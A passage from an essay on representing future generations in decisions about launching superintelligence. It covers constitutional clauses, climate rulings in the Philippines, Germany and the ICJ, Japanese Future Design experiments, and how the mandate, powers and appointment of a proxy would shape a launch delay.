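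This problem would be severe for a proxy on superintelligence. The power to delay a launch would matter most when a government was determined to go ahead, which is also when the government would have the strongest reason to remove the proxy. If a simple majority could do so in a week, the proxy could delay the launch only briefly. Putting the office in the constitution would make it harder to remove, although the Hungarian government had enough seats to replace the constitution as well.

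## Constitutional provisions and court rulings for future generations

A constitution can protect future people without appointing anyone to speak for them, by obliging parliament, ministers and judges to preserve certain things for later generations. Living people can then ask a court to enforce that duty. A government can't disable such a clause by leaving a post empty, as the Knesset did with its commission. But a court can't act until someone with standing (the right to bring a particular case) sues, and courts usually grant standing only to people whom the disputed act affects personally.

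### What constitutions promise

Araujo and Koessler, who made the best count in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021), report in a later summary for Verfassungsblog (2022) that 81 of 196 constitutions, or 41 per cent, explicitly mentioned future generations in 2021. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, put the share of written constitutions at nearly half. The Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC, 2025) counts 15 such constitutions among the European Union's 27 member states.

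Most of the growth came after 1990, when many African and formerly communist countries wrote new constitutions in the language of international human rights. Some of the growth may therefore reflect how people now write constitutions more than a new concern for future generations.

The legal force of these clauses varies widely:

- A preamble states a purpose and usually gives nobody a claim. The United States Constitution's preamble aims to "secure the Blessings of Liberty to ourselves and our Posterity".
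- A state goal gives the government a duty without giving any individual a matching right. Under Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law, in the Federal Constitutional Court's (2021) translation, the state must protect animals and "the natural foundations of life", partly because of its responsibility to people not yet born.
- An enforceable right lets people go to court. Article 112 of Norway's constitution begins, "Every person has a right to an environment that is conducive to health", and requires long-term management of natural resources so that this right is "safeguarded for future generations as well".

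State goals are now the most common kind of constitutional provision for future generations. Enforceable rights are stronger in principle, but Norway's Supreme Court has set a "very high" threshold for enforcing Article 112 of the constitution, and in 2020 it allowed oil exploration in the Barents Sea.

Araujo and Koessler find that these clauses deal with the environment, natural resources, public finance and the values of society. Article 20a might cover a superintelligence that destroyed the natural world, but probably not one that left nature unharmed and took away people's power to govern themselves. Anyone who sued over the danger to self-government would have to rely mainly on general rights, such as the rights to life and freedom.

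### Children who sued for the unborn

The best-known ruling on who may sue for future people is *Oposa v. Factoran*, which the Supreme Court of the Philippines decided in 1993. According to ESCR-Net's *Oposa et al. v. Fulgencio S. Factoran, Jr. et al*, a group of minors, represented by their parents, sued to make the environment department cancel existing timber licences and stop issuing new ones. They said deforestation violated their constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology, and claimed to represent generations yet unborn as well as themselves.

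A trial judge dismissed the case because he thought that the children had not identified a specific legal right, that logging policy was a political question, and that cancelling the licences would break the state's contracts. The Supreme Court disagreed on all three points. It held that the right to a balanced ecology was enforceable even though it appeared among the constitution's statements of policy rather than in its bill of rights, and that a timber licence is a privilege the state can withdraw, not a contract.

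The court ruled that the children had standing to sue "for themselves, for others of their generation and for the succeeding generations", in effect letting them act as proxies without being appointed by anyone. It reasoned that each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next, and that the children were carrying out this responsibility by defending their own right.

The ruling is weaker than its reputation. The children were losing their own forests, so they could probably have sued without mentioning future generations. The court also did not cancel any licences. It sent the case back for trial, where the children would have had to add the companies that held the licences to the case.

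### How the German court protected future freedom

In 2019 Germany passed a law requiring it to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. The law set yearly limits up to 2030 but left later limits to a government plan due in 2025. Several groups challenged the law, including children, people living on the German coast, people in Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations.

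In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that people not yet born "do not yet carry any fundamental rights in the present". The state has a duty to protect them, but under German law this is an objective duty, which doesn't give the unborn a right of their own. The associations, which called themselves "advocates of nature", also lacked standing.

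The living claimants argued that the law failed to protect their lives and health. The court agreed that the state had to protect them from climate change, but it gives parliament wide discretion over how. It finds a violation only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall well short of the goal. The 2019 law passed this test, and the court found no breach of Article 20a.

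The claimants won on the argument that allowing high emissions now would lead to severe restrictions on their freedom later. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so a country that wants to keep warming below a given limit can emit only a limited amount more. Suppose it has 100 units left, and a law lets it emit 9 a year for ten years. Only 10 units would remain for all the years after that. Because Article 20a obliges the state to stop climate change, a later parliament would then have to restrict driving, heating and manufacturing severely. A claimant who was 15 at the time of the ruling will be 25 in 2031, when those restrictions could begin.

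The court therefore treated the permission to emit as close to an interference with the claimants' later freedom. It required the state to justify the permission immediately, because by 2031 nobody could undo the emissions and a lawsuit might be pointless. The claimants in Bangladesh and Nepal lost this part of the case because German restrictions would never apply to them.

The court left the 55 per cent target in place but found that the law gave too little detail about how emissions would fall after 2030 (*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021). It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct this. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

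The ruling protects the future of people who already exist. *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, an article on the IACL-AIDC Blog, presents this as an advantage because courts can take this approach without deciding whether someone who doesn't exist can have rights. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* also urges lawyers to rely on more coherent legal tools. But this approach covers only the lifetimes of people now alive, a weakness it shares with Campos's plan to protect the unborn through living children.

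### What the International Court of Justice left out

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The General Assembly's question about states' obligations had explicitly mentioned "present and future generations". The court describes people now alive as "trustees of humanity", who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. It says that states must give "due regard" to the interests of future generations when they carry out their climate obligations. But it treats fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as an obligation in its own right.

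Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, says the International Court of Justice avoided deciding whether states owe future generations anything. Only its vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, concluded that they do, in a separate opinion. Lawrence worries that a government could satisfy the court by announcing that it had considered future people and then carrying on as before. Winzer and Adolph (2025), in *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice*, are also disappointed that the court didn't recognise future generations as having rights, but they expect the advisory opinion to influence national courts even though it isn't binding.

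Two regional courts have been bolder. In 2024, in a case that an association of older Swiss women had brought against their government, the European Court of Human Rights relaxed its rules on standing, partly because future generations have "no possibility of participating" in current decisions. In July 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights noted an "emerging trend towards recognising future generations as rights holders", though it left unclear whether anyone could bring a claim for them. Lawrence reported in September 2026 that the African Court was due to issue an opinion within months, in response to a petition that lists future generations as a vulnerable group.

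The International Court's idea of a trustee is narrower than Thompson's, because it covers living conditions but not later citizens' power to govern themselves. A superintelligence that kept everyone healthy and comfortable but let nobody change its rules might therefore satisfy the court.

### Who could sue over superintelligence

Yusuf and colleagues connect the UN's Declaration on Future Generations with the governance of AI. They recommend precaution and a global network to study what AI might lead to, but neither would give anyone grounds to sue. The climate rulings are a better guide to how a lawsuit might go.

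Under the German reasoning, a living teenager would be the natural claimant. She could say that a launch threatened her life and future freedom, and it wouldn't matter that it threatened everyone else's too. Following *Oposa*, she might also claim to speak for people born later. An association might do better under the European court's approach than in Germany.

People abroad would have a stronger case over a superintelligence launched in Germany than the claimants from Bangladesh and Nepal did. German driving restrictions don't apply to people in other countries, but a superintelligence could kill them. The Federal Constitutional Court left open whether Germany has a duty to protect people abroad.

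### Proving harm before a launch

Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, observes that courts usually act only after at least some of the harm has happened, which would be too late if a superintelligence launch killed everyone. For a claimant worried about superintelligence, the most valuable part of the German ruling is therefore the court's willingness to act early when a later lawsuit would be futile.

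But the German claimants could show that every tonne of carbon dioxide uses up part of what the country can still emit. A superintelligence launch with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, by contrast, would probably not cause one. In her separate opinion in the International Court's climate case, quoted by Lalonde, Judge Hilary Charlesworth distinguishes prevention, which deals with "risk", from precaution, which deals with "uncertainty". Superintelligence mainly calls for precaution, because experts disagree about how large the danger is.

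When the science is uncertain, the German court requires lawmakers to take account of sufficiently reliable signs that serious or irreversible harm is possible. The rule comes from Article 20a and concerns the environment, so a judge would first have to extend it to AI. The judge would then have to decide whether surveys of AI researchers are reliable enough, given how widely the researchers' estimates vary.

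Claimants would also have to choose what to challenge. Lalonde describes how young people in Canada had difficulty with both narrow and broad challenges. One group challenged a single oil pipeline, and a court found no evidence for their constitutional claims. Another group, which included Lalonde, challenged the government's climate policy as a whole. In 2020 a judge found that claim too broad, although an appeal court later let part of it continue. A claimant who challenged one AI company's licence might likewise fail to show that the company's system was dangerous, while one who challenged a country's entire AI policy might be told to be more specific.

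If companies need no licence, there may be no state decision to challenge, and the claimant would have to argue that the state had failed to protect her. The German test for this is easiest to meet when a government has taken no precautions. A government could therefore lose if it had ignored superintelligence but might win if it had passed a weak law requiring companies to test their systems.

### What a court could order

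A court that followed the German example would order parliament to pass a law by a certain date but let it decide the details. The German deadline was 21 months after the ruling, which is a long time if a company is nearly ready to launch. The claimant would need a temporary order to stop the launch, and a judge might hesitate to halt a project worth billions on disputed evidence. Where the state licensed developers, the *Oposa* court's view of timber licences would help the claimant, because a government could withdraw a licence without breaking a contract.

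An international court could require less of states and still be useful. The International Court of Justice held that states must take great care to prevent significant environmental harm, which includes assessing risks and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. If a later court applied the same duty to AI, a country might have to warn other states before allowing the launch of an AI system. Lawrence cites the legal scholar Jochen Rauber, who thinks the requirement of due regard for future generations already applies beyond climate.

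### Whether a duty to protect life could require development

Someone with a fatal disease could argue that the state must allow superintelligence because it might find a cure. But the state would have the same discretion that defeated the climate claimants, and a government that funded ordinary medical research would probably have done enough to protect that person's life. A court seems very unlikely to order anyone to build superintelligence for this reason.

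Developers might have more success in challenging a ban. The German court distinguishes duties of protection, which leave the choice of means to parliament, from defensive rights, which prohibit the state from doing certain things. A ban would restrict the freedom of researchers and companies, so the government would have to justify it. A government that allowed a launch would usually have to show only that its precautions were not badly inadequate. Still, the survival of everyone in the country would be a powerful justification for a ban.

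The argument about future freedom reduces this advantage, because the state must then also justify permitting something irreversible. But opponents of a long delay could use the argument too. The German court wants the opportunities of freedom to be spread fairly across generations, and the Inter-American Court says states should avoid disproportionate burdens on present as well as future generations. A 60-year-old facing a 29-year delay could say that it burdens her for the sake of safety that mostly benefits others. To win, she would have to show that an earlier launch would probably have helped her, which is as hard to prove as the harm a launch might cause.

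### Jefferson's objection and Rose's reply

Constitutional provisions meant to protect later generations also bind them to rules they didn't choose and may find very hard to change. Jefferson proposed that all laws, including the constitution, expire after 19 years, a period he calculated from mortality tables. James Madison and others objected that this would cause instability and violence and discourage long-term investment.

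In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) sides with Madison. He argues that later generations can govern themselves only if they inherit working institutions, including the ones they would use to change the rules. He also finds Jefferson's demand self-contradictory, because people who insist on leaving their successors completely free impose their own belief in self-government on them. They also leave the next generation free to bind the one after it.

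Rose says no generation can be completely free, because each starts with what the previous one left. He recommends "reflective paternalism", which means accepting that the living will shape later people's lives and trying to protect those people's ability to decide for themselves. He would keep constitutional restrictions to a minimum.

Rose also answers Beckman's claim that later people are bound only by laws they choose to keep. Someone born the year after a law passes can't help repeal it until she is old enough to vote, and even then most voters will be people who were alive when it passed. In a population with a constant median age of 31, about the world's present figure, people born after a decision would become a majority of the population after 31 years, and a majority of voters later still. If an irreversible launch happened within those 31 years, the people born since the decision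 would never have had enough votes to prevent it.

Rose's reply supports a constitutional rule that no government may hand over power it cannot take back. It gives less support to a permanent constitutional ban on superintelligence, because later generations could still govern themselves with a superintelligence they could switch off. It does not justify a constitution that a superintelligence enforces forever, because lasting constitutions help later generations govern themselves only if they can still amend them.

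## How a proxy's instructions change its answer

A proxy for future people would work from a mandate someone else wrote. Economists and psychologists have tested how much such instructions change people's decisions, mostly in games played for money and in Japanese town meetings.

### People told to speak for the future

In the Future Design Research Center's *Future Design Declaration*, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo traces his research to a dinner in Massachusetts in 2012. When he suggested letting an imaginary future generation negotiate with the present one, another guest told him that the Iroquois considered important decisions from the viewpoint of people seven generations ahead. Saijo and three colleagues turned the idea into a game, ran it with students at Kochi University of Technology in 2014, and published it in 2017.

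Five groups of three students played in sequence, and each group could see what the earlier ones had chosen. Each had ten minutes to agree on option A or option B. For the first group, A paid 3,600 yen and B paid 2,700. Choosing A cut the next group's payoffs from both options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. In some sequences, one student in each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although she was paid from her own group's money like everyone else.

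Of the 35 groups with a proxy, 21 (60 per cent) chose B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28 per cent) without one. The proxies seem to have persuaded other people, since 54 per cent of the other members in their groups ended up favouring B, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without a proxy. This supports Zwarthoed's conjecture that a proxy can change what living people care about. But 10 of the 33 proxies whose final opinion the researchers could classify favoured A, against the interests of the groups they were supposed to speak for. The 60 decisions also came from only 12 sequences, so the sample was effectively smaller than 60.

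Later experiments have had mixed results. When researchers ran the game in Bangladesh, adding a proxy did not help among people in cities. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had each person decide alone instead of negotiating. People who first considered the choice from the next generation's position made more sustainable choices. *When money is not enough* (2026) describes two experiments, with 1,167 and 1,093 people, in which just knowing that a later generation would be affected had a similar effect. A reminder may therefore do part of what a proxy does.

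In two other experiments, with about 3,200 people in total, participants were more willing to make sacrifices for later members of their own group than for outsiders. A proxy instructed to serve all humanity might still favour her compatriots.

### Town meetings and water bills

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan has used the method for real decisions since 2015. Some residents planned for 2060 as people living today, while others put on the town's festival coats and spoke as if they lived in 2060. Saijo says the first group mostly projected current problems forward, such as a shortage of nursing homes, and the second had more original ideas. In later meetings about the water supply, residents proposed raising their own water rates, and the town did so. The residents made a real sacrifice, but this doesn't show that role-playing led them to make it, since residents who had studied the town's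 ageing pipes might have accepted higher bills anyway.

A set of meetings in 2017 has the same weakness. Twenty-six residents discussed public housing and facilities, first as themselves, then as citizens of 2050, and finally from whichever perspective they chose. Their agreement that people today are responsible for the problems rose from 3.25 to 4.00 on a five-point scale between the second and third meetings. Only 20 people answered the last questionnaire, and no comparison group held three meetings without the role-playing.

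*Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey in Suita, a city of about 380,000 people near Osaka. The researchers sent questionnaires to 2,000 households and received 696 valid replies. People answered once as themselves and once as residents of 2050 looking back. As residents of 2050 they were more willing to accept higher water rates, but the average increase they would accept rose only from 30 to 33 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone answered as themselves first and then read two pages explaining the method, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

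People's expectations of the future made a larger difference. Among people who had the same instructions and answered as Suita's future residents, those who imagined the city declining by 2050 would accept an increase of 37 per cent, while those who imagined it thriving would accept 24 per cent.

Hara, Ikenaga and Arai (2025), in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, tried a similar exercise with local policymakers. According to Fuchigami and colleagues, the exercise made the policymakers' long-term planning more flexible and led them to give more weight to water users.

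### Protecting later players by voting

People can also protect the future without a proxy. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If the group took more, every later group got nothing.

When players decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share, but the minority usually emptied the pool. Only 4 of 18 pools survived the first group, and none lasted until the fourth. When the researchers had each group vote and gave every player the median (middle) of the five proposed amounts, all 20 pools survived in every generation.

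Voting worked only when it bound everyone. In another version, three players had to follow the vote and two could take what they liked. In simulations of 15 generations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 per cent of these pools survived, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. The same problem would arise if a moratorium on superintelligence bound only some developers.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some of their 415 players only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units, and voting still protected the pool.

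Even in this version, players knew that taking less could only help those who came later. The same is true of option B in Saijo's game, and nearly true of repairing water pipes. These experiments test whether people will give something up for a choice they know is good for the future, but with superintelligence, people disagree about which choice is good for the future.

A closer test would offer a choice between giving later groups 2,700 yen for certain and giving them an 80 per cent chance of 10,000 yen, or else nothing. A proxy for those groups could sincerely argue for either option. None of the experiments described here offered such a gamble, so they show that instructions can make people more concerned about the future, but not that this concern would make them cautious about superintelligence.

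### AI systems as proxies

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their human users. Users can correct an agent that misstates their opinions, but people who have not yet been born cannot correct a proxy that speaks for them today.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes two roles for an AI representative. A delegate votes as the people it represents would vote, while a trustee acts in their best interests even when they would currently choose something else. Researchers usually judge AI representatives as delegates, by comparing their answers with what people say in surveys. An AI proxy for future people would have to be a trustee, and there are no survey answers to compare it with.

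An AI proxy might also account too little for how people will change. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) questions whether language models can represent changes in values and culture, because they learn from the writing of particular present-day cultures. A model told to speak for people in 2190 may describe 2190 as people in the 2020s imagine it. Human role-players have this problem too, but a government could appoint a varied group of them, whereas a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots.

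Having the copies debate one another might not help. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses AI agents modelled on the participants to recreate a 2017 South Korean citizens' deliberation about the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. It finds that agents can produce what looks like deliberation without matching the population's opinions or changing their positions because of what other agents say. So a transcript full of thoughtful disagreement is weak evidence that the agents' conclusion resembles what a real assembly would decide.

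People may also try to influence the system. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a questionnaire on how worried respondents are that AI representatives could be manipulated or biased. Both worries are serious here, because a company that wants to launch superintelligence might also supply the model that represents future people.

A safer use of AI would be to test a human proxy's instructions before the proxy receives them. A legislature could give several models the same evidence and a hundred versions of the instructions, and see which changes in wording reversed the verdict. This could expose a phrase that unintentionally determined the verdict, though it wouldn't reveal what future people want.

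### One case, four mandates

Binder's example can also show how much a mandate matters. In it, launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. As in Bostrom's model, a successful launch raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. Four proxies accept all these figures but have different mandates.

| Mandate | Likely verdict | What the verdict depends on most |
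|---|---|---|
| Serve the next two generations | Delay for about 16 years | How soon the people served are born, and how much longer a launch would let them live |
| Serve all possible people | Delay for about 29 years, with no permanent ban | Background risk, and whether future lives would be good |
| Prevent grave harm only | Delay for 28 years or much longer, or forbid | What counts as grave harm, and how much risk is acceptable |
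| Preserve later generations' power to decide | Delay for about 29 years, then allow only on conditions | Whether people could still correct the system or switch it off |

The first proxy serves everyone born in the next 60 years and tries to give them as many years of life as possible. She would wait until year 16, when launch risk is just under 4 per cent and further delay would take more years of life from her people than it added. A proxy for babies due in the next few months would wait about six years. The first proxy waits longer because most of the people she serves will not yet be born in the first years of a delay, so they can't die then. If a launch only doubled lifespans to 146 years, she would wait about 19 years.

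The second proxy applies the waiting rule. Including digital people would make her oppose a permanent ban more strongly, but it wouldn't shorten the delay.

The third mandate leaves the most room for interpretation, though it sounds the simplest. If the proxy must prevent any chance of grave harm from a launch, she can never approve one. If she may accept a 1 per cent risk, she waits 28 years. A limit of 0.1 per cent means waiting 50 years, and each further tenfold reduction in the limit adds another 22.

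She must also decide whether an untreated disease counts as grave harm. If it does, delaying a launch also causes grave harm, and she has to weigh that against the harm a launch might cause. If she agreed with Tännsjö that extinction harms no future person, she might object on future people's behalf to a launch that would leave them miserable, but not to one that might leave nobody alive.

The fourth proxy wants to avoid extinction too, but she also worries about lock-in. Suppose there is a further 5 per cent chance that a small group would use a safe system to hold power permanently. More safety research wouldn't reduce this danger, so she would ask for conditions such as divided control and a reliable way to switch the system off. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, she would accept a delay of about 50 extra years to remove that 5 per cent chance. She would also reject a worldwide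 ban that later people could not lift.

In this example, all four proxies would wait longer than self-interested living people, who would launch after eight months. The proxies agree on this partly because of the figures used. If launch risk started at 5 per cent and fell by only 1 per cent a year, the first two proxies would launch at once, while a proxy who could accept no more than a 0.1 per cent risk would wait almost 400 years.

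### What a proxy can make others do

Two proxies with the same mandate can affect the outcome differently if they have different powers. Suppose the second proxy, who wants a 29-year delay, can veto a launch. She can stop a government that plans to launch next year. But if the government is so cautious that it plans to wait 80 years, her veto can't make it launch sooner, even though she thinks the extra 51 years are a mistake.

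A veto on launches therefore lengthens delays even when the people who hold it have no bias towards caution. Suppose a government plans to launch after 29 years, and a proxy is equally likely to believe that the right delay is 10, 29 or 60 years. The average of those delays is 33 years. But her veto can only postpone the launch, so she changes the plan only if she prefers 60 years, and the average delay becomes 39 years. If three proxies held these three opinions and each had a veto, the delay would be 60 years. If they voted and adopted the median, as in the game designed by Hauser and colleagues, it would be 29 years.

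A power to postpone launches has the same one-sided effect, but a weaker one. That may be acceptable, because people can launch later but can't undo a launch. Still, a legislature that creates such a power should know that it is favouring delay, even if the mandate requires impartiality.

A proxy who can demand reasons can challenge either side. She can make a minister explain why a launch should not wait another year, and later make his successor explain why a ban should continue. The Welsh commissioner has a power of this kind. But a determined government can give its reasons and go ahead anyway.

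A power to propose laws can achieve things that a veto cannot. Suppose a proxy persuaded parliament to fund enough safety research to cut launch risk by 20 per cent a year instead of 10. The best delay for all possible people would fall from 29 years to 17, and launch risk at the end of the delay would be about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.9. Both sides of the dispute could welcome that, but parliament would have to agree to fund the research.

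### Who chooses the proxy

Proxies with identical mandates and powers can still disagree about the facts. In the fixed case, a proxy for all possible people would wait 7 years if she thought each year of research halved launch risk, but 79 if she thought it cut the risk by only 1 per cent. The proxy's beliefs therefore change the delay more than the choice between the first two mandates does. On a small scale, people in the Suita survey who had different expectations of the city also gave different answers to the same questions.

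A minister who wanted an early launch could therefore appoint someone sincerely optimistic about safety research and give her a faultless mandate, while one who wanted a ban could appoint a sincere pessimist.

Requiring two-thirds of parliament to approve the appointment would exclude some extreme candidates, but it would also let a minority keep the post empty. Elections also have a drawback, as groups in earlier research cited by Balmford and colleagues cooperated less when elected representatives decided for them.

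A lottery is harder for a minister to manipulate, but a small panel may not resemble the public. If 60 per cent of the public favours a long delay, a random panel of 15 people will still have a majority against it about 21 per cent of the time. A larger panel makes this less likely but makes detailed discussion harder.

Byskov and Hyams prefer separate representatives for separate issues, because different issues call for different experience. A specialist proxy on superintelligence could question developers more closely than a general commissioner. But many of the people who know the technology best have worked for the companies building it or have campaigned against them, so a government would have to choose between an expert and someone who hasn't taken a side.

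### Mandates that leave the verdict open

One way to make a mandate less likely to decide the verdict in advance is to state clearly whom the proxy serves, including people who would be born during a delay and people who might exist only after a launch. Otherwise, the proxy can reach almost any verdict by choosing whom to count. But writing such a statement would require legislators to take a position on possible people and digital minds, which many would rather avoid.

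The mandate should also tell the proxy to count lost benefits as well as harms, so that it doesn't automatically read "protect future generations" as "forbid". But this instruction gives developers a reason to exaggerate the cures they expect to find, so the proxy would need advisers who could check those claims.

A separate body could estimate the risks, and the proxy could show how her verdict would change if those estimates were too high or too low. Readers could then tell whether she disagreed with the government about the facts or about what it owes to future people. But some of the fight over appointments would move to the new body, and a government could pick the number it liked from a published range of 7 to 79 years.

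Legislators could require reasons for delay as often as they require reasons for a launch. They would still have to decide whether to allow launches in the meantime, and no mandate can be neutral on that point. Barring launches until parliament agrees favours caution, while allowing them unless parliament objects favours development.

Even a careful mandate will have to be applied to situations its writers did not foresee. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares judges with AI models because both have to apply general instructions to new cases. He quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that people making rules for the future are handicapped by "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Legislators writing a mandate on superintelligence have both handicaps, since they don't know what the system will do or exactly what they want the proxy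 to protect.

Caputo argues for combining rules with examples, as courts do when they use earlier cases to interpret a law. Before choosing a proxy, legislators could agree on how the mandate applies to several imagined launches, including a fairly risky but reversible one and a very safe but irreversible one. The examples would guide the proxy and make it easier to notice if she ignored her instructions. But by choosing the examples, legislators could also settle her verdict without anyone saying so. If every launch that the examples permit has a risk below 1 per cent, then in the fixed case the legislature has already chosen a delay of at least 28 years.
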